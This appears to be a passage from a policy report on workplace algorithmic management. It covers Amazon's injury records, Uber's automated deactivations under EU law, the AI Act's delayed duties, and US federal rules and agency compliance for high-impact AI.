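An employer must record a work injury if it leads to time off, restricted duties or medical treatment beyond first aid. Ice, bandages and ordinary doses of non-prescription painkillers count as first aid. Amazon runs first-aid centres in many warehouses, so its own staff often decide whether an injured worker gets treatment that makes the injury recordable.

The Senate HELP Committee suspects that this keeps the official injury rate down. OSHA found that one Texas warehouse had listed only 7% of 476 injuries over two years as recordable, and that more than half of the injured workers had returned to the first-aid centre at least once. It also found 11 unrecorded injuries in a month and a half at a New York warehouse. A slide from an internal presentation recommended putting injured workers on light duty only on the day of the injury. Light duty limited to that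 day does not by itself make an injury recordable.

Amazon denies hiding injuries. It says that OSHA found only small clerical errors, that the centres provide nothing beyond first aid, and that workers may see an outside doctor whenever they like. Many of the 476 injuries may have been small cuts. An outside doctor could review a random sample of the first-aid records to estimate how many injuries Amazon should have reported.

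The employer also influences how serious an injury looks in the records. If it offers an injured worker light duty, such as dusting, the case no longer counts as lost time. According to the Strategic Organizing Center, Amazon's lost-time injuries fell from 2.4 per 100 workers in 2021 to 1.2 in 2024, while light-duty cases were 4.5 per 100 in both years. The total fell, so relabeling alone does not explain the drop in lost-time injuries. But the total is a safer measure of progress than the lost-time rate, which Amazon says improved by 75% between 2019 and 2023.

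Critics can also misuse injury counts. Engadget reported in a headline that Sanders claims nearly half of Amazon's warehouse workers were injured during the 2019 Prime Day sale. The underlying figure is an annual rate of nearly 50 injuries per 100 workers, and it includes minor injuries. At that rate, about one worker in 100 was injured in the week of the sale.

### Quota laws and ergonomics cases

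California passed the first warehouse quota law in 2021. It requires employers to tell workers in writing about any quota and the penalty for missing it, and it lets workers request their own speed data. The law bans quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. New York followed with a similar law, and by December 2024 four states had one, according to the Senate HELP Committee, which recommended a federal version.

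What these laws cover depends on what counts as a quota. California fined Amazon nearly $6 million in June 2024 for failing to disclose its quotas, and Amazon replied that it had no "fixed quotas". A worker who must stay ahead of the slowest 5% has no fixed number to meet but can still be fired for being too slow. A law that covered only fixed numbers would therefore leave out targets based on other workers' speed, which most need explaining.

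Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* describes how union members in New York used state law to get state investigators into a warehouse after alleging that Amazon had ignored safety laws.

Regulators have had less success challenging the pace of work itself. Washington State cited Amazon four times in 2021 and 2022 for unsafe practices, and Insurance Journal reports that Judge Stephen Pfeifer ruled on the company's appeal in July 2024. According to Amazon, he heard six weeks of testimony, including evidence on Soteria's flaws, and concluded that the state had not established that the pace was hazardous. A state appeals board upheld the decision that October. Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024) reports that the state then planned to take the case to superior court.

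This ruling is Amazon's best evidence because each side could present experts and challenge the other's. The Senate committee offered no comparable hearing. But the state had to prove a hazard, so its failure to do so doesn't show that the pace is safe.

The federal case was settled in December 2024. According to Amazon, OSHA withdrew nine of its ten ergonomic citations, and the company accepted one about how workers at an Illinois warehouse handle televisions. Amazon agreed to continue its existing ergonomics programme and was not ordered to adopt new safety controls. The fines in such cases are small. OSHA proposed penalties totalling less than $300,000 for more than 50 violations over two years, which equals about four minutes of Amazon's profit in 2023.

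### Who gets to see the evidence

Nobody outside Amazon could judge Soteria or Elderwand when the company made its decisions. Workers didn't know that one team had linked warnings about speed to injuries, or that another had set an upper limit that the average picker exceeded. The committee learned of a third study only from testimony in the Washington case. That study found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries at robotic warehouses, but little or none elsewhere. The committee received no internal emails and none of the data behind the studies, so it could not tell whether Soteria or Core AI was right.

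Forcing companies to publish every internal study might further discourage them from doing such research. Amazon's researchers studied useful questions, and another employer could conclude from the Senate report that it is safer not to study them. New York City's bias audits create a similar incentive.

A better rule would require every large warehouse employer to report the underlying data, whether or not it studies the data itself. OSHA already publishes injury data for each warehouse. If employers also had to report expected and actual work rates, warnings and dismissals for each job, outside researchers could check whether injuries rise when targets do. Employers would still need to keep more detailed records for regulators, who need data on individuals to tell whether a worker slowed down before or after getting hurt.

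Better data would not help someone who has just received an automatic warning. The committee recommended a federal bill that would stop employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss people, a practice that European law already restricts. A worker also needs to see the record quickly and have it reviewed by someone who isn't judged on the warehouse's output. Low-level managers told the committee that their bosses judged them by their teams' productivity, which gives them a reason to let a doubtful warning stand.

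## Uber's account deactivations and European Union law

Uber's drivers find passengers through its app, so the company can end their work by deactivating their accounts. Four drivers, three in Britain and one in Portugal, took Uber to court in Amsterdam after it deactivated their accounts over suspected fraud that its systems had flagged. *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* (Lomas, 2023) reports that an appeal court ruled largely in the drivers' favour in April 2023. The case tested a European rule against leaving serious decisions about people to software alone. Two newer laws, the Platform Work Directive and the AI Act, go further. But most member states have missed the deadline for putting the directive into national law, and the EU has postponed the AI Act's main duties for hiring and worker management until December 2027.

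### The fraud team in Krakow

WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, describes how the drivers lost their accounts. Uber sent each driver a notice accusing them of breaking their contract by committing fraud. Nobody at Uber spoke to them or heard their side, and they lost significant income.

The drivers relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, for example when the decision is necessary for a contract. Even then, the company must let the person put their case to a human and contest the decision.

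Uber replied that its software only flagged cases, which staff on a risk team in Krakow then investigated by hand. A lower court had accepted this account in March 2021, but the appeal court did not. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, explains that under European guidelines a human review counts only if it is more than symbolic and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. Uber had not shown that its team's review was much more than symbolic. The court had no examples or figures for drivers who had spoken to the team before it made a final decision.

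Some of the staff in Krakow may have examined cases carefully, but the outcome depended on evidence, and Uber could not prove that they had. A company that wants to rely on human review needs to record what the reviewers looked at and how often they disagreed with the software. The court refused one driver's request, and the case did not settle whether any of the drivers had committed fraud.

### What Uber had to explain

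Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person subject to such an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. According to Metikoš, the court required the companies to disclose which factors the software had considered and their weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the person to understand the reasons for the decision. Some scholars had read Article 15 as giving a right only to a general description of the system.

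The more useful part of the ruling is the requirement that the driver understand the reasons. The aggregate weights would not help much on their own, because a driver who learns that cancelled trips count heavily towards a fraud score still needs to know which trips looked suspicious.

The court issued three judgments that day, covering both Uber and its rival Ola. The judgments also dealt with software that matches drivers with passengers and sets fares. Both companies said that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court answered that this could not justify withholding everything, because they could protect their secrets by disclosing only part of the information.

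Uber did not fully comply. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance. The order concerned two drivers, whose union, ADCU, says in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that the judge questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information. In 2026 the foundation WIE International brought a collective claim against Uber on behalf of people who have driven for it since December 2020 in any of seven countries.

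Metikoš mainly criticizes the court for limiting the right to an explanation to decisions made solely by software. A worker whose manager follows a software recommendation may therefore get no explanation, even if the recommendation was decisive. Austria's data protection authority had read the same article more broadly in 2020. The Dutch reading also gives companies an odd incentive to add a modest human review, which could remove the worker's right to know how the software works.

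The EU's highest court reduced this problem in December 2023, in a German case about credit scores. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a developer whose hiring scores largely determine which applicants an employer rejects.

### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024 for people who work through apps such as Uber and Bolt. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review and must get a reasoned reply within two weeks.

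These rights to reasons and review cover decisions that software supports as well as those it makes alone, so a platform cannot avoid them by having a person make the final decision. They also apply to self-employed workers. With these rights, Uber's drivers would have received reasons without going to court.

The directive requires platforms to evaluate how their automated systems affect workers at least every two years, and to involve workers' representatives. If a platform finds a high risk of discrimination, it must change the system or stop using it. The people who oversee the system need training and the authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for using that authority. The directive also bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók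 védelmét*).

Platforms must also assess whether their software creates risks of accidents or of mental or physical strain, and must not use it in ways that put undue pressure on workers. For example, a delivery company that penalises late riders should consider whether its deadlines encourage them to run red lights. These safety rules protect only people in an employment relationship, which many platforms deny having with their workers. The directive therefore requires countries to presume employment when the facts suggest that the platform controls the work, though the platform can try to prove otherwise.

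The directive would not apply to the software in Amazon's warehouses, because a warehouse is not a labour platform. A platform could also easily comply with the rule that a human must decide without properly reviewing each case, since one member of staff could approve a hundred deactivations in an hour. The two-yearly evaluation could reveal this, but only if it examines how often staff disagree with the software.

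### Which countries met the deadline

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states had to have in place by 2 December 2026. Haász, citing a count by the news site EUobserver, reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published work plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met some of the requirements, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status.

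The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) counted only three countries, not including Lithuania, in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. According to them, about 43 million people in the EU work through apps.

By late September, when its upper house asked the government for a bill, Germany had not published a draft law to implement the Platform Work Directive (Eurofound, *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026). The Czech Republic had published a draft, and Szabová expected its main provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027 (*Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, 2026). Unions fear that some countries will use implementation as an opportunity to weaken existing labour laws (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, 2026).

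The delay matters because a worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until the country has passed a law to implement it. A driver in Berlin whose account Uber deactivates this month can still rely on the GDPR, which applies directly throughout the EU. But the driver may first have to argue about whether a human review was genuine, as the drivers in Amsterdam did.

### How the AI Act divides the duties

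The AI Act covers a wider range of employers. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including software that filters job applications, allocates tasks according to workers' behaviour, monitors their performance or helps decide whom to dismiss. It then gives separate duties to the developer and the deployer. For a hiring tool, these are the main ones:

| | Developer | Employer |
|---|---|---|
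| Before use | Identify and reduce risks (Article 9) and design the tool so that people can oversee it (Article 14) | Appoint trained overseers with real authority, and inform workers and their representatives (Article 26) |
| During use | Collect and analyse data on how the tool performs (Article 72) | Monitor the tool and keep its logs for at least six months (Article 26) |
| After a serious incident | Report it to the authorities, usually within 15 days (Article 73) | Inform the developer and the authorities immediately (Article 26) |

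Article 14 requires that the person overseeing the tool be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The design must also help that person stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. An employer can't meet all of these requirements through training. If the tool displays only the word "low" beside an applicant's name, even a well-trained recruiter can't tell what the label is based on.

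The final Act also contains a right to an explanation, which was missing from the original proposal that Metikoš discussed. An applicant rejected based on a high-risk system's output can ask the employer what part the system played, even if a human made the decision.

### The developer must monitor, but the employer has the results

A developer can see its tool's scores, but usually not what happened to the applicants. The employer knows whom it interviewed, whom it hired and how those hires performed. Under the Act, the data for a developer's monitoring may come from deployers, who must inform the developer "where relevant". The Act does not clearly require an employer to share its hiring results with the developer.

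One employer often has too few applicants to notice a problem. Suppose 300 men and 300 women apply to an employer, and a tool leads it to interview 10% of the men and 8% of the women. The employer interviews 30 men and 24 women, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the same thing happens at 100 employers, they interview 3,000 men and 2,400 women, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. Only the tool's developer deals with all 100 employers, but it needs their results to make this calculation. It would also need to check each employer separately, to avoid the pooling problem in New York's audits.

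The duty to report serious incidents has the same weakness. These incidents can include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination could qualify. But a developer that never receives the hiring results may never learn of discrimination it would have to report.

The six-month minimum for logs is also too short for hiring. An employer may need a year to find out whether a new employee is doing well, and by then it could have deleted the record of how the tool scored that person. The minimums of four years in California and three in Colorado are much more useful.

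Developers could solve much of this by contractually requiring employers to return anonymised results in a standard format. The European Commission could encourage this in its guidance on monitoring plans, due by 2 September 2027. Under the original Act, the Commission would have imposed a common template, but the amendments made the template voluntary to give developers more flexibility. That may suit unusual products, but it will make hiring tools harder to compare.

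### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them:

| Date | What applies or is due |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, including hiring and worker management |
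| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The regulation postpones the chapter that contains Articles 9, 14 and 26, but not the one that contains the monitoring and reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73. This probably makes little difference in practice, because those duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the rule that defines high-risk systems is in the postponed chapter.

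The EU's case for the delay is that the technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Applying the duties anyway would have raised costs, because each developer would have to guess how to comply. This is a reasonable argument for delaying developers' duties, since a company that designs a tool around its own reading of Article 14 might have to redesign it when the standard appears.

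The argument for the delay is much weaker for the employer's duties, because an employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell its staff that software is monitoring them, keep logs, or give a reviewer the authority to overturn a decision. The EU could have kept those duties on schedule and postponed the rest. The delay also penalises companies that spent money to be ready by August 2026, since competitors that did nothing now have another 16 months.

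Another drawback of the delay is that more systems will qualify for an exemption for older systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2030 in any case. Developers can also sell further copies of the same model without complying. A hiring tool launched in early 2027 would have had to comply from the start under the old timetable, but may now be exempt for years. Developers update software so often that many tools will probably lose the exemption, but a developer could put off a useful redesign to keep it.

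The amendments could also help applicants by letting developers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to strict safeguards. This removes one excuse for not testing for bias, although the provision creates no general duty to test.

### Whether human reviewers catch the errors

All three laws rely on people to correct software, and the experimental evidence on whether they do is mixed. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy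 fell less, from 82% to 46%.

A hiring experiment found a similar effect. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, the participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The participants weren't professional recruiters, who might take more care when deciding about real jobs but also have less time for each applicant.

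*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, found better results at a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania. A technical fault made the hotline's software show staff some incorrect risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval.

One likely reason for the difference is that the hotline staff had heard the caller describe the situation, which gave them information the software lacked, while the radiologists had only the image and the suggestion. If so, a reviewer who sees only the data behind a fraud score will add little, and telephoning the driver was the most useful thing Uber's team could have done. A driver might explain, for example, that two accounts shared a phone because a married couple both drove for Uber. Reviewers may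 also do better if they record their own view before they see the score.

Reviewers also need time. If ten people must review 2,000 flags a day, they have about two minutes for each, which is not enough for a phone call. Like drivers who use Autopilot, they may also become less attentive if the software is usually right. A platform can reduce the load by sending reviewers fewer, better-founded flags, or by suspending accounts only in urgent cases so that the rest can wait for a proper investigation.

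A reviewer with authority can reinstate a driver without needing approval from the manager whose fraud targets depend on deactivations. The directive's ban on punishing reviewers helps, but a company can still discourage reversals in other ways, such as requiring written justification for reversals but not for confirmations.

The share of decisions that reviewers reverse is a useful measure, but it doesn't show how many wrong decisions they miss. Suppose two platforms each flag 1,000 drivers for fraud, and reviewers at each clear 20 of them, all innocent. Both have a reversal rate of 2%. The first platform flagged no other innocent drivers, so its reviewers caught every mistake, but the second flagged 200 innocent drivers, and 180 of them lost their accounts.

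An independent team could tell the two platforms apart by reinvestigating 100 randomly chosen deactivations at each and interviewing the drivers. It would find no wrongful deactivations at the first and about 18 at the second. Between audits, a platform could slip invented cases with known errors into its reviewers' queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch only 5 out of 50, the platform should stop deactivating accounts based on their reviews.

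## The US government's rules for its own high-impact AI

While the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI, US federal agencies had to meet similar rules by 3 April 2026. The rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. Its director, Russell Vought, issued them in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21. They require an agency to apply safeguards to each "high-impact" use of AI or end that use. The agency can avoid some or all of the safeguards if it runs the system as a pilot, grants itself a waiver, or decides the use is not high-impact.

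The memo covers AI that agencies develop, buy and use, but it does not regulate private companies. It gives members of the public no rights they could enforce in court.

### What counts as high-impact

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) defines a use of AI as high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety, or access to employment or services such as housing. The memo lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Those affecting safety include controlling vehicles or robots that could seriously injure someone, and assessing patients' risks. Those affecting federal jobs include screening applicants, managing performance and recommending discipline. The list would cover a sepsis alert in a veterans' hospital, as well as software like Amazon's if an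 agency used it to warn its own slow workers.

An agency official can overcome the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use does not meet the definition. The usual argument is that a person makes the decision and the AI only helps. Under the memo, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so that argument should not be enough by itself, but it often seems to be. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but "determined not". FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that DHS justified most of the 46 exclusions by describing the AI as support for a decision. One of the excluded uses, a Palantir tool, helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS says the tool outputs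 only addresses, but officers who act on a wrong address could go to the wrong home.

Agencies apply the test very differently. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) classed 215 of its 367 uses as high-impact, including AI that helps review colonoscopy results, although a doctor presumably makes the diagnosis. The Department of Health and Human Services classed only 2 of its 447 uses as high-impact. The difference in their work is probably too small to explain that gap.

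The Biden administration's version of the rules covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on that policy, suggests asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Her test is easier to apply because nobody has to judge how much weight an official gave to a score. It would also cover many more uses, so it would work best if trivial ones had lighter requirements.

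### The minimum practices

An agency must apply seven safeguards to each high-impact use of AI. Before deployment, it must test the system under conditions that reflect real use and complete an impact assessment. Afterwards, it must monitor the system, train the people who operate it, and provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. It must also offer a timely human review and an appeal "when appropriate", and take feedback from users and the public.

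The impact assessment must compare the AI's expected benefit with the agency's existing process, which gives the agency a benchmark before the old process disappears. The official who accepts the risk must sign the assessment after seeing comments from a reviewer who took no part in developing the system, so there should be a named person who has to explain the decision if something goes wrong. But the reviewer works for the same agency, and the public inventory generally shows only multiple-choice answers about whether the testing and review took place, not the findings.

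The monitoring requirement is vaguer. Agencies must monitor for harm to the system's performance and security, including effects that may violate privacy or civil rights law, but they do not have to measure what happens to people after the AI's decisions. An agency could therefore check that a screening tool still gives consistent scores without finding out whether the people it selects can do the job.

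### How a pilot escapes the safeguards

A pilot of a high-impact use is exempt from all seven practices if it meets four conditions. The agency must limit the pilot's scale and duration. The chief AI officer must certify that the pilot may go ahead, and the agency must record the certification centrally. People who may interact with the AI should be able to opt in and out "when possible", with enough notice to make an informed choice. Finally, the agency must apply the minimum practices "where practicable".

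The exemption ends when the pilot becomes routine use. By then the agency must have tested the system, completed the signed impact assessment and put the other safeguards in place, unless it has a waiver.

The memo sets no maximum number of people or months for a pilot. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) doesn't clarify the limits, because it defines a pilot circularly, as a use deployed "in a limited test or pilot capacity". Neither document requires agencies to measure anything during a pilot. Agencies have to report on safeguards in the inventory only for fully deployed high-impact uses, so outsiders can't tell which practices an agency found practicable during a pilot.

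There is a good case for some exemption for pilots. An impact assessment covers costs, benefits and effects on people, which an agency may be able to learn only by trying the system. If every small trial needed the full set of documents, agencies would run fewer trials and might rely on the developer's demonstration instead. In interviews for *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a report from the Brookings think tank, several government technologists who had successfully expanded pilots said it was important that a supervisor had explicitly given them room to experiment. The technology also changes so fast that a pilot may be out of date before it reaches full scale.

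The case against is that a pilot affects real people, and an agency can keep renewing it. In July 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, moved a licence plate tool back to pilot status, although DHS had said the tool became operational in September 2025. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that ICE gave no reason and deleted the tool's entries on safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress". The change was proper if ICE reduced the tool to a small trial, but if ICE changed only the label, the tool has lost its safeguards while reading as many plates as before. Drivers also probably can't opt out of having their plates read.

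An agency could keep the benefits of the exemption by sizing a pilot to what it needs to learn. Suppose it wants to know whether a screening tool makes serious mistakes in more than 1% of cases. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for Penda's audit, staff would need to check about 300 randomly chosen applications by hand and find no serious mistakes. The chief AI officer could certify the pilot for that number of applications, publish the end date, and require staff to switch the tool off on that date unless the agency has completed the minimum practices.

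### Waivers and the duty to stop

A waiver lets an agency use a system routinely without following one or more of the practices. The chief AI officer must first assess the risks of that particular system and find in writing that following the practice would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this decision, must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and must confirm every year that it is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver with its reasons. The National Archives is stricter and allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to The National Law Review.

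These conditions are stricter than those for the other two ways to avoid the safeguards:

| | Who decides | Time limit | Practices excused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Chief AI officer | "Limited", with no figure | All, though they apply where practicable |
| Waiver | Chief AI officer | Confirmed every year | Those named in the waiver |
| Finding that the use is not high-impact | An appropriate official, who notifies the chief AI officer | None | All |

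An agency that wants to avoid the safeguards therefore has little reason to ask for a waiver. The memo requires agencies to publish their reasons for deciding that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact, but OMB's reporting instructions set a procedure and a deadline only for waivers.

If a high-impact use doesn't comply and has no exemption, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. The word "safely" matters because switching off a system that staff depend on can also cause harm, as the hospitals using Epic's sepsis model argued. OMB can check compliance through periodic reviews, the yearly inventory or a direct request. The memo sets no penalty for an agency that keeps using a noncompliant system, and the official who would have to stop it works for the agency that wants it.

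### What happened at the April deadline

For 2025, 41 agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, of which 445 (12%) were high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally of OMB's data, shows that the VA, the Department of Justice and DHS had 86% of the high-impact uses. Examples from the VA include summaries of clinical data and a call centre voicebot (Government Executive, 2026). Another 110 uses were presumed high-impact, but agencies decided they were not.

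These inventories mostly describe the position shortly before the deadline. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. AI Analytics counts 16 high-impact uses with an established appeal process. That is a poor result, but comparing it with all 445 high-impact uses makes it look worse than it was, because the total includes pilots and systems still in development, for which agencies did not have to answer. Of the 128 uses for which agencies answered, 16 had an appeal process, 78 had one in development, and 34 were reported as exempt from the requirement.

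In April, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and its later report on DHS give a mixed picture:

| Agency | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Reported on safeguards for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or returned them to development |
| Labor | Said its one high-impact use complied |
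| NASA | Said its one high-impact use complied, but listed monitoring as unfinished and had no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one pilot; gave no information on appeals for its other two uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet comply |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
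| Homeland Security | Updated its inventory in July; retired three high-impact uses, moved one back to a pilot and reclassified at least two |
| Justice | Had published no update when FedScoop reported in April |

The VA alone added entries for 90 uses, so some of the missing information was late. But agencies describe their own safeguards in these entries, and NASA's entry shows that an agency may claim to comply while its inventory lists unfinished work.

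OMB's consolidated inventory does not show how many uses complied by the deadline or stopped because of it. The agencies in the table retired at least eight high-impact uses or returned them to development, not counting the licence plate tool that ICE moved back to a pilot. Some of these uses may not have broken the rules. The State Department's, for example, was a pilot and could have been exempt. The same agencies removed the high-impact label from at least five uses. Some of these decisions look reasonable, such as Energy's reclassification of Microsoft's general office assistant. Others are hard to judge. Customs and Border Protection, for example, removed the label from a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and erased the safeguards it had listed.

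FedScoop found that very few agencies were using waivers. One was the Department of Energy, which had waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it classed the tool as not high-impact and so did not need a waiver. Waivers are probably rare because agencies found it easier to reclassify a system, call it a pilot or report that the work was still in progress, rather than because almost every system complied.

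Outside auditors have not filled the gap. GAO (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, examined OMB's guidance rather than agencies' compliance, and found that the guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified. The office had earlier found most agencies' AI inventories incomplete or inaccurate. It could now choose 50 deployed high-impact uses at random and ask for the signed impact assessment for each. It would soon learn whether "yes" in the inventory usually means that the document exists.

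### The ICE recruits who got the wrong training

In the autumn of 2025, ICE was hiring large numbers of officers. Recruits with police experience took four weeks of online training, while everyone else had to attend an eight-week course in Georgia that covered immigration law and gun handling. ICE used an AI tool to scan recruits' CVs and identify those with experience. The Independent, citing a January 2026 NBC News report, says the tool assigned everyone with the word "officer" in their CV to the shorter course. That included compliance officers and people who wrote that they hoped to become ICE officers, according to Gizmodo's *AI Tool Reportedly Sent ICE Recruits Into the Field Without Proper Training*.

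According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1343* (2026), ICE found the error itself, reviewed the CVs by hand and sent the affected recruits for more training. By then some had reached field offices, and the unnamed officials who spoke to NBC did not know how many had started making arrests without the full course. That number is the most important measure of the harm, and ICE should be able to work it out from its training and posting records.

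A small test would probably have prevented the error. Futurism reports that officials told NBC the tool had flagged most new applicants for the shorter course. Someone could have read 30 randomly chosen flagged CVs in perhaps an hour. If only one in ten of the flags was wrong, that person would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake.

An appeal process, by contrast, would have done little. A recruit wrongly given the shorter course may not know about the mistake, and has little reason to appeal because the shorter course leads to paid work sooner. The people at risk are colleagues and members of the public who encounter an armed officer without the right training, and they never see the decision.

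It is unclear whether ICE classed this tool as high-impact. Its January 2026 inventory lists an "AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool" that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score candidates, and labels it high-impact. But ICE dated that tool's first use to January, months after the training error, so it may be a different tool. The earlier tool should have counted as high-impact under the memo's definition, because its output seems to have decided who got which training, which affected both the terms of a federal job and public safety. Even with that label, ICE would not have been required to test the tool in time, because agencies had until April 2026 to put the safeguards in place. ICE was also already using the tool in the inventory while it was still working on the pre-deployment testing, impact assessment and independent review. It had retired that tool by July.

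### New advice on screening applicants

On 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, encouraged agencies to use more AI in hiring. Filling a federal job takes 87 days on average, according to OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. OPM also thinks agencies have been too cautious about the high-impact label. Its director advises in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) that using AI to screen CVs, or even to score and rank candidates, is typically not high-impact if an official independently reviews the application and justifies the decision from the underlying documents.

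Under Kupor's conditions, an agency must treat the use as high-impact if officials in practice approve the AI's output without looking at the application, whatever the agency's procedures say. Agencies should also check the tool's accuracy on samples, especially when it would remove someone from consideration. The agency needs a record that the human review was genuine, which is close to the Amsterdam court's reasoning about Uber.

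A genuine review takes time. If an official needs ten minutes to read a full application, 1,000 applications take about 167 hours. An AI summary that points to the right documents might halve that, but to save much more, an agency will have to let officials skip some of the reading, which makes the use high-impact. An agency under pressure to hire faster has little reason to notice this change.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, welcomed the clearer instructions but criticised this part of the memo. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) quotes his objection that a tool can have "a really significant impact on an outcome" without being classed as high-impact. Kupor reminds agencies that the high-impact label does not prohibit them from using a tool. An agency that is unsure whether the label applies could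 therefore keep it and do the testing, which may take a few days of staff time for a CV screening tool.
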